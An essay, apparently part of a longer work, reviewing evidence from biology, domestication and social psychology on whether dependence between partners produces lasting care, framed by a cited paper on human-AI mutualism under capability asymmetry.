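In a 2006 review, the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways a mutualism can break down: the partners may die out, one may become a parasite, or one may abandon the other and live without it. They concluded that parasitism is a relatively rare outcome and that abandonment may be common. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites them for the claim that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other, and applies that claim to people and AI.

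A partner can also give less without becoming a parasite. In a 2015 study, Dylan Weese and colleagues grew clover with rhizobia from plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years and with rhizobia from unfertilised plots. Plants grown with bacteria from the fertilised plots were 17 to 30 per cent smaller, because those bacteria had evolved to be worse partners in soil where the plants needed them less.

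This is hard to reconcile with Kiers's finding that nitrate makes soybeans' sanctions more severe, which should favour helpful bacteria. One possible explanation is that well-fertilised plants form fewer nodules, so fewer bacteria live where a plant can reward or sanction them. The studies also covered different species and lengths of time. Still, it seems clear that sanctions do not guarantee good partners once the plant has another source of nitrogen.

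Over evolutionary time, some plants have abandoned their root fungi. Most land plants trade sugars for phosphorus and other minerals with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow inside their roots. In 2018 Gijsbert Werner and colleagues used the evolutionary tree of seed plants to estimate that plants had completely given up these fungi about 25 separate times. The loss lasted only where the plants had taken up with other root partners, such as different kinds of fungi, or had another way to get nutrients, such as trapping insects or living as parasites on other plants. The estimate is inferred from living species, but 25 losses are few for a partnership some 450 million years old, which suggests that plants rarely give up the fungi permanently unless they have a substitute.

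An even closer partnership has ended in the same way. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with usable energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved into the host cell's nucleus, and Mohseni notes that this put the host in control of them. Mitochondria also help build iron–sulphur clusters, small components that many essential proteins need to work. Even organisms that live without oxygen and get their energy in other ways have usually kept a remnant of a mitochondrion.

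In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues searched the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, and found no sign of a mitochondrion. They did find a set of genes, originally from bacteria, that let the cell build iron–sulphur clusters without one. Its ancestors most likely acquired these genes first, then lost the mitochondrion because it no longer did anything they needed. More than a billion years of mutual dependence had left the host with no tendency to keep its partner, because selection preserves whatever is useful now, regardless of how long a partnership has lasted.

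Cooperation between species can end within a few human generations when one side loses interest. Van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022) report in *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* that people in parts of Africa have turned from honeyguides to beekeeping or other sources of sugar. The birds still want wax as much as ever. In some of these places they still try to lead people, who no longer know how to follow or don't care to. In others, according to many anecdotal reports, people stopped responding generations ago and the birds have largely stopped guiding.

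People have also ended such partnerships through violence while both sides still had something to gain. After European settlers killed a cooperating dolphin in Moreton Bay, Australia, the other dolphins reportedly stopped working with people. At Twofold Bay, also in Australia, orcas helped whalers hunt until settlers killed two of the orcas and many of the others left. The slaughter of baleen whales was probably another reason they left. A wild partner that depends on people only for extra food can usually survive without them, so it can leave when they become dangerous.

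### Partners that learn and feel

One could object that selection in microbes is weak evidence about beings that learn and feel. A plant cannot value its bacteria apart from their effects on it, so nothing holds the two together once those effects stop mattering. An animal with feelings may become attached to a particular companion, and may stay attached after the companion stops being useful.

People also continue a partnership for reasons other than economic need. Eswatini has a large sugar industry, and only 15 per cent of the honey-hunters in Nhlabatsi and colleagues' survey relied much on selling honey. Most hunted as a pastime they had learned as boys herding cattle. About three-quarters had hunted in the year of the interview or the year before, though the researchers recruited them through a radio advertisement for honey-hunters, so we can't estimate from the survey how many people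 have given up. Likewise, van der Wal and colleagues expect professional fishers to abandon the dolphins for better equipment sooner than amateurs who come for the company and the tradition.

These people may love honey-hunting or fishing more than they love the bird or the dolphin, and they still get honey and fish from the partnership. But the reply is right that the microbes can't show what dependence does to a creature capable of attachment. They show only that two living things can depend on each other completely for a very long time without either caring about the other. So anyone who thinks dependence leads to care has to say what else is required.

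Repeated contact with the same individual may keep partners of different species helping each other, but honey-hunters and honeyguides have little of it. Each hunter meets many birds and probably seldom meets the same one again. Fishers in Laguna know particular dolphins but meet them only at the water's edge. Dogs, horses and cattle have lived beside the same people for years, often from birth.

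## Did domestication make people and animals care for each other?

Domesticated animals live so closely with people that they should be the best place to look for care between species. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines domestication as a lasting mutualism in which one partner gains a large influence over the other's reproduction and care to secure a steadier supply of something it wants. The other partner benefits by doing better than its relatives outside the relationship. Dogs, for example, far outnumber wolves. Mohseni counts domestication among the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners.

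Zeder (2012) described three routes into domestication. Some animals, probably including the ancestors of dogs and cats, came to human settlements for food and only later fell under human control. Sheep, goats and cattle were prey until hunters began to manage the herds. Later, people who already knew what domestication could do set out to capture and breed horses and donkeys. Animals that came for food may have needed people long before people needed them. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) describes how rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, more than 500 years before chickens became part of people's diets.

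Lord and colleagues doubt that domestication always benefits both sides, since livestock also brought people new diseases, probably including measles. They propose calling a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside the environments people create. Kohl (2025) objects in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use* that this definition includes bed bugs and excludes racehorses, and proposes adaptation to human use as the criterion instead.

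Neither definition includes care. Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, feed much of humanity and could not live as they do without farmers. Yet people treat pet dogs far better, perhaps because any one chicken is easy to replace.

### What made the foxes tame?

Animals that depend on people might become friendlier for that reason alone, or people might make them friendlier by breeding from the tamest. A Russian experiment on foxes helps separate these explanations. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes (a dark form of the red fox) from Soviet fur farms. His team put a hand into each cage and bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear.

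Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, described the results in 1999. The team allowed only about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males to breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from inheritance. Their top grade went to foxes that whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked the experimenters. The share of pups that reached this grade was 18 per cent in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after forty years.

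Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, in Canada, had bred since the 1880s, as Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) show in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. This contradicts the popular story that ten generations of breeding turned wild foxes into something like dogs. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry, and a photograph from 1922 shows him holding a farm fox. The white patches and floppy ears that made Belyaev's foxes famous also occurred on the Canadian farms. The researchers found no record of Canadian farmers deliberately breeding for friendliness, though experts at the time believed that docile foxes had more young.

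Trut disagrees about the founders' temperament. She says fewer than 10 per cent of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*. The published comment *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but finds the critics' test for a domestication trait too strict. Much of this argument is about coats and ears, and the critics accept that the selected foxes differ from the others in heritable ways, including the age at which pups most easily form social bonds.

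Lord and colleagues point out that people raised and fed both the selected and the unselected foxes. Dependence therefore cannot explain the difference between them. If Trut is right about the founders, most foxes were still hostile or afraid after some seventy years of relying on farmers for every meal. If her critics are right, the farm foxes were already fairly friendly, but farmers had been choosing which ones to breed throughout those years. Belyaev also tried to breed wild river otters, but few of them bred in captivity, and he gave up.

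So selection by people produced most of the tameness that one might have attributed to need. But the experiment doesn't show that the foxes care about anyone. A fox that whimpers for attention wants something from the person at the cage door, and the hand test would not have identified a fox that was concerned for the experimenter's welfare.

### Are dogs attached to people, and is that care?

Psychologists study a child's attachment to a parent with the strange situation test, in which the parent and a stranger take turns leaving and re-entering an unfamiliar room. In 1998 József Topál and colleagues adapted the test for 51 dogs and their owners. The dogs explored and played more when their owner was there, and stood by the door more when they were left with the stranger. In 2001 Márta Gácsi and colleagues found that dogs in rescue centres began to treat a person the same way after three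 ten-minute sessions. Half an hour is hardly long enough for a dog to come to depend on someone, so dogs seem ready to attach themselves to whoever is kind to them.

Wolves may have some of this readiness too. Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) hand-raised ten wolves and twelve dogs under the same conditions and tested them at 23 weeks. Both the wolves and the dogs sought out a familiar person more than a stranger. The sample is small, but the result suggests that domestication strengthened an ability some wolves already had.

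Miho Nagasawa and colleagues (2015) looked for a hormonal basis for the bond between dogs and their owners. They measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and maternal bonding, in the urine of 30 dogs and their owners before and after half an hour together. Eight of the dogs gazed at their owners for much longer than the other 22, and oxytocin rose more in those eight dogs and their owners than in the rest. Eleven hand-raised wolves rarely met their owners' eyes. In another experiment, the researchers sprayed either oxytocin or salt water into the noses of 27 dogs. Female dogs that received oxytocin looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin then rose as well, although they had received none. Nagasawa and colleagues proposed a loop in which gaze raises oxytocin and oxytocin prolongs the gaze, and suggested that it had developed as dogs and people evolved together.

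The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. The researchers sorted the dogs by how long they gazed, so the eight pairs may already have been closer. The spray had no such effect on male dogs. In 2019 Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found no clear rise in oxytocin after dogs and owners had friendly contact. Gwendolyn Wirobski and colleagues (2021) compared pet dogs with hand-raised wolves and dogs that lived in packs. They concluded that life experience, rather than domestication, explained why the pet dogs released more oxytocin during contact with people. That would fit the idea that living closely with a particular person matters more than ancestry, although pets also differ from pack dogs in many other ways.

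Attachment is also different from care. A toddler who clings to his mother is attached to her but may have no thought for her welfare. An experiment by Joshua Van Bourg and colleagues (2020) comes closer to testing for care. Sixty pet dogs each saw their owner calling out in distress from inside a large box, which had a door light enough for a dog to move. Twenty of the dogs opened it. Only 19 opened the same box to get food, and 16 of those 19 freed their owners, so many of the dogs that didn't free their owners probably didn't know how. But 16 dogs also let their owner out when the owner was calmly reading aloud. Their owners' distress may have moved the dogs, but a desire for company can explain much of what they did.

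It is also hard to observe whether a dog's feeling for people would outlast its need for them, because a pet dog always needs to be fed. Only people's feeling for dogs has been tested this way on a large scale.

### What happened when Americans stopped needing horses?

In 1900 the United States had about 21.5 million horses and mules, which pulled its ploughs, wagons and streetcars. Kilby's (2007) counts at five-year intervals, in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, rise to 26.5 million in 1915 and fall to 3.1 million in 1960, a drop of 88 per cent. Cars alone did not start the decline. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* notes that the number of horses did not fall immediately after Ford released the Model T in 1908. The first Ford tractor followed in 1917. By 1940 about 14 million horses and mules remained, and their number fell by more than six million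 over the next decade.

Breeding fewer foals could account for much of this fall, but owners probably also sent a great many horses to slaughter once a tractor could do their work. Between 1945 and 1955 the count dropped from 11.6 million to 4.3 million, or 63 per cent. Even if no foals had been born in that time, a herd with ages spread evenly up to 25 years would have lost only 40 per cent to old age. The real herd was probably older than that, since breeding had already slowed, and the official counts missed some riding horses, but these probably don't explain the whole difference.

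The number of horses has since partly recovered. Kilby explains that the Department of Agriculture's census misses most people who keep a horse or two at home, which is why it counted 3.75 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys in 2002, while a horse industry survey found 9.2 million horses a year later. She thinks the higher figure is closer to the truth. The industry estimated 7.2 million horses in 2017 (American Horse Publications, *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released*) and 6.65 million in 2023 (American Horse Council, *Economic impact study*). The 2023 figure is about a quarter of the number in 1915, while the human population has more than tripled.

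Many horses are now used for racing or kept as companions. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* notes that the breeding of Thoroughbred racehorses began to rise steadily in the 1920s, while the total number of horses was falling. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* describes a survey of almost 28,000 people in the horse world, from 116 countries, in which two-thirds called their horse a partner or family member and only 1 per cent called it a work animal.

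When farmers no longer had to keep horses, those who didn't enjoy them stopped, so most of the remaining owners wanted them for some other reason. A survey of present-day owners therefore can't show that dependence turned into love, or how farmers felt about their teams in 1915. Some of those farmers no doubt kept an old mare after the tractor came, but few replaced her when she died. A farmer could care deeply for that mare without wanting any more horses. Caring for the remaining animals doesn't ensure that a population survives, and people often cared for the horses they still had even as the horse population nearly died out. Butler had offered people's kindness to their horses as grounds for hope in 1863, when demand for horses would keep growing for another half century.

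### Animals kept for company

Pets are the best evidence that people can care for an animal that does no work. Most pet dogs do no herding and little guarding, and their owners spend more on food, surgery and medicines than any work the dogs do is worth. But company is also a return, so caring for a pet that pleases its owner doesn't meet the test of the deaf collie. Owners who nurse an incontinent old dog through its last year come closer to meeting it. Owners who give up a dog because it has become inconvenient are evidence against such care. American shelters still put down several hundred thousand dogs and cats a year.

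The United States used around 4,000 dogs in the Vietnam War and brought only about 200 home. Handlers had lived beside these dogs, and many wanted to keep them, but the military classed the dogs as equipment. The handlers still cared about the dogs when the military no longer needed them. For decades this didn't change what happened to the dogs, because the decision was made by an institution that had depended on them but hadn't lived with them. Congress changed the rules in 2000 so that handlers and others could adopt dogs at the end of their service.

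Something similar happened with horses that nobody owned. Kilby recounts that until the 1960s people could round up free-ranging horses and sell them for pet food. A 1971 law then protected the herds on federal land as living symbols of the pioneer West. By 2006 the government was keeping some 26,000 captured horses and burros (wild donkeys of domestic descent) in holding facilities, at a cost of over half of a yearly budget of about $40 million. Until December 2004, animals that nobody would adopt stayed in government care for life. Congress then allowed their unrestricted sale to end the expense. The public cared enough about an animal the country no longer needed to fund its upkeep for decades, but only up to a certain cost.

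### Living on the other partner's terms

Throughout this history, people decided which animals would breed and how many would live. The animals changed a great deal as a result, much more than people did. Lord and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that any human population has evolved in response to a domestic one. Their best candidate is the ability of some adults to digest milk, which is unrelated to how people feel about cows.

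The foxes show how one-sided domestication can be. Trut wrote that the institute had once covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of foxes it culled from the breeding herd. A fox's response to a hand in the cage therefore helped to decide whether it was bred or killed for its pelt. The experiment selected only the foxes for affection, and after forty years the surviving ones were very fond of people.

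Affection doesn't remove the imbalance of power between people and domesticated animals. People have bred pugs and French bulldogs to have flat, babyish faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. Their owners often love them dearly and choose the same breed again, and buying another helps to produce more dogs that suffer in the same way. This imbalance is one reason some philosophers would grant domesticated animals a kind of citizenship.

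Horses, unlike pugs, could manage without people in much of the American West. Kilby reports that feral herds there have few predators and can double in five years. Although these horses need nothing from people, people still control their numbers. The government sets an upper limit for each range, removes the surplus and gives some mares contraceptives.

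## When likeness and dependence come apart, which does human concern follow?

A farmer's concern for an old collie might come from having needed it, from their years together, or from its childlike helplessness. These causes usually occur together, and most people we depend on are also like us. Psychologists and economists have tried to separate these causes by varying who is in need, who belongs to which group, and whose earnings depend on whom.

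### A student, a child and two dogs

Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, describes an experiment he published with three colleagues in 2005. They asked women at the University of Kansas to read a draft article for the student newspaper about a volunteer helping Kayla, who had badly broken a leg, with her exercises. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, a five-year-old dog or a four-month-old puppy, but the story was otherwise the same. The women then rated how similar Kayla was to themselves and how much empathic concern they felt, Batson's term for feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need.

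Participants rated the student as most like themselves and the dogs as far less so, but they felt least concern for the student. On a scale from 1 to 7, concern averaged 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the adult dog, 4.84 for the puppy and 4.25 for the student. If concern depended only on likeness, the student would have ranked first and the dogs last.

The readers needed nothing from Kayla in any version, so the result doesn't show that we care for those we need, either. Batson thinks the human tendency to nurture children extends to strangers who seem childlike, and even to pets. Dependence still matters in his explanation, but there the other depends on being looked after, whereas Hume's merchant loved the partner on whom his own profits depended.

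The scores fit Batson's explanation imperfectly. The puppy scored lower than the grown dog, although one would expect a puppy to bring out more parental feeling. The child scored higher than either dog, so people may somewhat prefer their own species. These gaps may be due to chance, since the only significant difference Batson reports is between the student and the other three.

A similar experiment used a crime instead of an injury. *None of them had it coming* (American Animal Hospital Association, 2017) describes how researchers showed 240 students at Northeastern University fictional reports of an attack with a baseball bat. The victim was a one-year-old baby, a puppy, a six-year-old dog or a man in his thirties. The students expressed about as much empathy for each dog as for the baby, and less for the man. Some students may have suspected the man of provoking the attack, a suspicion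 less likely to arise over Kayla's broken leg. Both experiments measured what people said they felt, not what they would have given up to help.

The primatologist Frans de Waal, commenting on Batson's essay, argued that empathy depends on identifying with another. He noted that mice become more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if they know that mouse. Batson replied that de Waal was describing feeling what another feels, while he himself meant feeling for another. We can feel for an unconscious accident victim who is feeling nothing. Both may be right, since likeness could make it easier to catch another's feeling without being necessary for concern. Batson holds that we can feel concern for very dissimilar others as long as we value their welfare, which leaves open why we come to value it.

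### Groups that share only a label

In the 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to find what makes people favour their own group. He planned to start with groups so meaningless that nobody would favour them, and then add possible causes. He and his colleagues sorted people by their supposed taste in paintings, or by whether they overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. Participants then divided money among others whom they knew only by group and number. To his surprise, they favoured their own group before he had added any of the possible causes.

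Researchers have since found the same bias when they assign people to groups openly at random. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, lists dozens of its effects. People like and trust fellow members more, remember their faces better and feel more empathy for their pain. Some of these preferences appear by the age of three. Dunham argues that favouritism can't require anything these experiments leave out, such as conflict between the groups or a flattering portrayal of one of them.

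It's less clear that dependence was absent from Tajfel's experiments. Participants couldn't give money to themselves, but they all received money from other participants. In *Social identity theory*, Rabbie, Schot and Visser (1989) reinterpreted the favouritism as rational self-interest. They varied who decided a participant's earnings. Participants who depended on only one group gave more to that group, whether it was their own or the other one. The group labels were the same in both cases, so likeness can't explain why participants favoured different groups.

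Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, found that favouritism towards one's own group disappeared when participants didn't depend on anyone else for their rewards. They think people usually favour fellow members in the hope of getting more themselves. Everyone in a group gains if all its members favour one another, but one member's generosity can't make the others generous. The strategy therefore doesn't work, even though the set-up makes it easy to believe it will.

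Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari tested this expectation in 2000 with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to keep their money or give it to the other. Each player earns more by keeping it, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both give than if both keep. When students chose at the same time, they gave more to members of their own group. When a student chose first and knew that the partner would see the choice before responding, this preference disappeared. A player who can influence a partner directly has less need to rely on shared group membership as a sign that the partner will cooperate.

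In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled the research on cooperation within and between groups. On average, people cooperated more with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium difference. The difference was 0.19 in games such as the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no say, and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's earnings depend on what the others do.

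If generosity follows a bell curve, a figure of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen person giving to a fellow member would be more generous than one giving to an outsider about 55 times in 100. At 0.42, this rises to about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Balliet and his colleagues also concluded that the bias came from helping insiders more, not from wanting to hurt outsiders.

So dependence appears to account for more than half of the favouritism in social dilemmas, though the two figures come from different games that may differ in other ways. The remaining 0.19 may not be due to the label alone, because people who have spent their lives in groups where favours tend to be returned may keep favouring their own group in a laboratory where favours can't be returned.

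Dunham accepts that favouritism in cooperation shrinks or disappears when members stop depending on one another, but notes that they still like their own group more. He suggests that the bias has two sources. People already think well of themselves and extend this to anything connected with them, including a group they have just joined. They also expect members of a group to support one another, and this expectation drives most of the cooperation.

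His reply is good, because care is closer to a feeling than to a division of money. Liking someone isn't the same as being concerned for their welfare, but empathy for their pain is closer, and Dunham classes that empathy with feelings about one's group, not with cooperation. A shared label may therefore produce a little concern without any dependence. But people don't always prefer their own group. Dunham notes that Black children in South Africa on average rate white South Africans more positively than their own group, which he attributes to white people's higher status there.

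Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Groupy and Not Groupy Behavior*, Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2018) had the same participants divide income in both trivial and political groups. Many favoured their own side in both, but 34 per cent treated the two sides alike. Some people seem readier than others to favour their own side, whatever the group.

### When group members get to know each other

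Members of Tajfel's groups never met, unlike people in real groups, who talk and work together. Makimura and Yamagishi (2003, in Japanese) repeated the experiment of Karp and his colleagues with groups whose members interacted. This time participants favoured their own group when dividing rewards, even when their own rewards didn't depend on anyone else. In written answers, they attributed this to their personal bonds with particular members and their liking for them, not to attachment to the group itself.

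Makimura and Yamagishi concluded that neither of the main theories explained the result. The participants weren't trying to put their group ahead of the other one, and they couldn't have expected anything in return through the game. People may flatter themselves when they write about their own motives, but the pattern fits the participants' explanation. Contact seems to have given them a reason to be generous that neither the group label nor the money supplied, as it does for many people who care about a particular old dog.

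In a 1954 field experiment, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues made two groups of boys depend on each other after the groups had become enemies. The researchers chose 22 boys who were very much alike, all about eleven, white, Protestant and middle-class, and who had not known each other before. They took the boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups. A few days of competition for prizes were enough to produce insults, raids and burnt flags.

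Bringing the groups together for meals and films did little good, so the researchers made them need each other by creating problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a food truck that wouldn't start. After several of these, the boys were no more alike than before, but the share of their friendship choices that went to the other group had risen from about 7 per cent to 36 per cent in one group and 23 per cent in the other.

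The evidence from Robbers Cave is weaker than it looks, because the study had only two groups and no comparison camp, and the boys also spent more time together as the days passed. The researchers, who posed as camp staff, had a strong interest in the outcome, and an earlier camp in 1953 had failed to produce the hostility they expected. Even so, the hostility between the groups is hard to explain by a lack of likeness.

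### Strangers who trade

Most people now depend on strangers for food, clothing and work. If dependence leads to concern, people who rely more on markets might treat strangers better. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and his colleagues tested a version of this idea with more than 2,000 people in 15 societies, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners.

Their participants played three games for a sum worth about a day's local wage. The first was the dictator game, played with an anonymous partner. In the second, the ultimatum game, the partner can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing, so even a selfish person has a reason to offer a decent share. In the third, an onlooker can pay to punish someone who makes a low offer. The researchers measured a community's reliance on markets by the percentage of its calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering.

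The average offer in the dictator game ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, to 47 per cent in rural Missouri. People in communities that bought more of their food made more equal offers. In some of the games, people who belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam) did too. The researchers estimated that moving from a community with no market food and a local religion to one that bought all its food and had a world religion would raise offers by about 23 percentage points in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the game with an onlooker.

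This isn't a direct effect of dependence. The anonymous partner came from the player's own community, so the game didn't test whether people favour a useful stranger over a familiar neighbour. Foragers also depend heavily on each other, probably more than shoppers do. Markets differ in that people deal with many strangers, and Henrich and his colleagues argue that successful trading societies developed norms of fairness for such dealings. A person can follow a norm of equal division without caring about the person who gets the other half.

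Religion offers another explanation. In 2016 Benjamin Purzycki and his colleagues reported on 591 people in eight communities who divided coins between themselves or their neighbours and a distant stranger of the same religion, and who could cheat in private. Participants who believed more strongly that their god knew about and punished wrongdoing kept closer to the rules. They gave the stranger fewer coins than honest play required, but more than other participants did. Shared religion may also be a form of likeness, because it gives people who have never met something important in common.

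It is also uncertain which causes which. Communities that already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade with them, and good courts or police could encourage both trade and fairness. Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco addressed part of this problem in 2022 by comparing people within the same villages. They gave 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages tasks in which they could cheat for gain without being caught. People who earned their living in the market cheated anonymous strangers less than those who lived mainly by hunting and fishing for themselves. The market earners also treated outsiders and fellow villagers alike, while the hunters and fishers were more honest towards fellow villagers.

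Since neighbours live under the same laws and attend the same churches, differences between societies can't explain this result. But more honest people may be more likely to find or keep paid work. Not cheating someone also requires less concern for them than helping them. The Greenland study suggests that people who rely on strangers tend to treat them more fairly, but it provides little evidence about whether they care how those strangers fare.

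### Bumblebees, raccoons and chimpanzees

The theory that people care most about the species that help them most comes from models that Darragh Hare, Kern Reeve and Bernd Blossey published in 2018. To prepare a test of it, Lee and colleagues asked each of their American respondents about one of 15 wild species, including moss, redwoods, spiders and deer. About 43 people answered for each species.

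An earlier survey had sorted these species into plants, "nice" animals and "nasty" ones. The groups don't closely follow likeness to humans. Americans put the bumblebee among the nice animals and the raccoon among the nasty ones, although the raccoon is a fellow mammal with hands rather like ours. Bumblebees pollinate crops and raccoons raid dustbins, so dependence seems to explain these two cases better. But the nasty animals also included spiders and bats, which eat large numbers of insect pests, and the nice ones included deer, which eat crops and cause road accidents.

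The theory can accommodate these cases if concern follows the benefits people perceive, which may differ from the real ones. But this makes the theory harder to test, since people may believe an animal is good for them because they already like it. One of the five statements in the final questionnaire on shared fate is about shared emotion, so a person who is fond of deer could score highly for that reason alone. The study did not test the prediction.

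The evidence for likeness is stronger here than in the experiments on groups. In 2019 Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre showed pairs of photographs to about 3,500 people, drawing on a set of 52 species that included plants, insects and mammals. They asked some people which of the two they felt better able to understand emotionally, and others which they would save if both were in danger. On both questions, people were less likely to choose a species the longer ago its ancestors had separated from ours.

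People get far more from wheat than from chimpanzees, yet few would save a wheat plant before a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees are more like us, but they can also suffer, which wheat presumably can't, and most people take that into account. Our close relatives tend to have faces and voices that make their suffering easy to recognise. The preference may therefore reflect a judgement about which creatures have feelings to protect, and people may make that judgement mainly by resemblance.

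### Shared fate in a pandemic

A disaster can tie people's fortunes together without making them more alike. Guevara Beltran, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 1,006 people in several countries from March to August 2020. They asked participants 14 times how much they felt their fortunes were tied to other people's and how inclined they were to cooperate.

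Over those months, people's sense of shared fate tended to rise while their inclination to cooperate fell, which suggests that a sense of shared fate is not enough to produce cooperation. The virus complicates this inference, because a neighbour who could bring you groceries could also infect you. When infections were more common in their area, people were less inclined to cooperate, and their sense of shared fate grew more slowly.

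Comparisons between people favour the dependence account more. Those with a strong sense of shared fate reported a steady or growing inclination to cooperate, while those with a weak sense of it reported a declining one. But people who are already generous may be more likely to agree that we are all in this together, and the researchers measured what people said they were inclined to do, not what they did. Guevara Beltran and colleagues also cite a study in which American adults played the dictator game several times during the same months and gave more when the threat from the virus was greater where they lived.

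Such effects may not last long. Guevara Beltran and colleagues report that volunteering in the United States doubled after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but was back to its usual level two weeks later. Requests and offers in online mutual-aid groups rose sharply in March 2020 and had returned to normal by July. The effects of war seem to last longer, since people exposed to its violence were more cooperative in games played up to twelve years later. But they were more cooperative only with their own group, so shared danger may strengthen ties within a group without making its members kinder to outsiders.

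### When shared fate makes people feel alike

Deckhands on fishing boats rely on one another to stay alive, and this may make them feel similar. So if a survey found that they felt very similar to their crewmates and took great risks for them, that wouldn't by itself show that care follows likeness. Guevara Beltran and colleagues list perceived similarity among the feelings that positive interdependence produces. They cite research on nine-year-olds who had lived through an earthquake, an event that doesn't pick out children who are already alike. Those it had affected more were more likely to see other children as part of their own group, and felt closer to them.

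Real likeness can also result from cooperation. De Dreu and colleagues argue that people who help each other repeatedly develop their own habits, rules and ways of speaking, which outsiders find hard to follow. A preference for similar people can explain who joins an existing group, but not how strangers formed it or why similarity attracts people. Even a random label can make people feel alike. According to Dunham, people assigned to groups by chance judge fellow members to be more similar to themselves and assume those members share their traits.

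Likeness can also affect whom people believe they depend on. Tomasello and his colleagues suggest that likeness serves as a clue to who one's partners are. If so, the deckhands might help a newcomer from their own town because they expect him to be reliable. Or they might simply like people from their own town and, because they like them, come to believe that they all depend on one another.

Statistical adjustment won't settle which of these is right. If relying on crewmates makes deckhands feel alike, and feeling alike makes them help, then comparing only deckhands who feel equally alike would hide part of the effect of dependence. Adjusting for dependence could likewise hide part of the effect of likeness. The experiments of Rabbie, Karp and Batson avoid this problem because the researchers decided who depended on whom, or who Kayla was. But the experiments lasted about an hour and involved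 small sums of money or a newspaper story, whereas a deckhand may spend twenty years with the same crew.

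## How could a need turn into care for its own sake?

A deckhand may keep visiting an old crewmate years after an injury ended the man's time at sea. He no longer relies on the man's help aboard ship, so he must have another reason to visit. If that reason is concern for the man himself, anyone who bases care on dependence has to explain how needing him could have led to it. Some explanations rely on natural selection, which may have led creatures that needed partners to evolve feelings that don't depend on what they get back. Others focus on a single lifetime, during which someone may start helping for gain and come to want the other's good.

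### Feelings that replace calculation

In his 1971 paper on reciprocity, Trivers also argued that natural selection had shaped the emotions to manage the exchange of favours. We tend to like people who will probably return our help, and liking them makes us want to help them. Gratitude prompts us to repay a favour, and it is stronger when the favour helped us more or took more from the giver. Guilt prompts someone who has cheated to make amends before the partner breaks off the relationship.

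A person with these feelings doesn't have to think about future favours. She may want a sick friend to recover simply because she is fond of him, and that would be care in the full sense, even though fondness spread among her ancestors because it brought them help.

Selection might favour fondness over calculating each friend's worth because calculating takes time and effort. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use this kind of burden to explain how concern for others could evolve. One feeling that leads to roughly the right behaviour in many situations may serve a creature better than a separate strategy for each.

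However, Trivers's own evidence suggests that these feelings follow the return quite closely. He cites an experiment by Dean Pruitt in which people gave more back to someone who had given them 80 per cent of one dollar than to someone who had given them 20 per cent of four dollars, although both gifts were worth 80 cents. He also cites an experiment in which people who thought they had broken an expensive machine were more willing than others to volunteer for a painful study, but only if someone had found out. Guilt of that kind protects the relationship more than it helps the victim. If selection can make guilt this selective, it could also make fondness fade once a friend has nothing left to give. Such feelings would outlast the need only if they were not sensitive enough to change when it ended.

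### A partner who wouldn't cheat even if it paid

The economist Robert Frank suggested why selection might favour feelings that don't depend on getting something back. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he imagines a talented cook and a shrewd manager who could run a restaurant together. Each would have chances to cheat without being caught. If each expects the other to cheat whenever it is profitable, they won't open the restaurant, and both will be worse off. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat can find a partner, as long as the partner can recognise this about them.

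Frank makes a similar argument about marriage. A spouse who stays only while the marriage is their best option will leave when somebody better comes along or when their partner falls ill. Someone whose love doesn't depend on such comparisons is safer to marry. That love may mean passing up later opportunities, but it wins a partner who would otherwise have been wary.

This argument goes further than Trivers's, because in it partners gain by staying loyal even to those who can no longer give anything back. A collie that could choose its owner would look for a farmer who keeps her dogs even after they go deaf. Real collies can't compare farmers this way, so farmers have never had to compete for dogs by being loyal to them.

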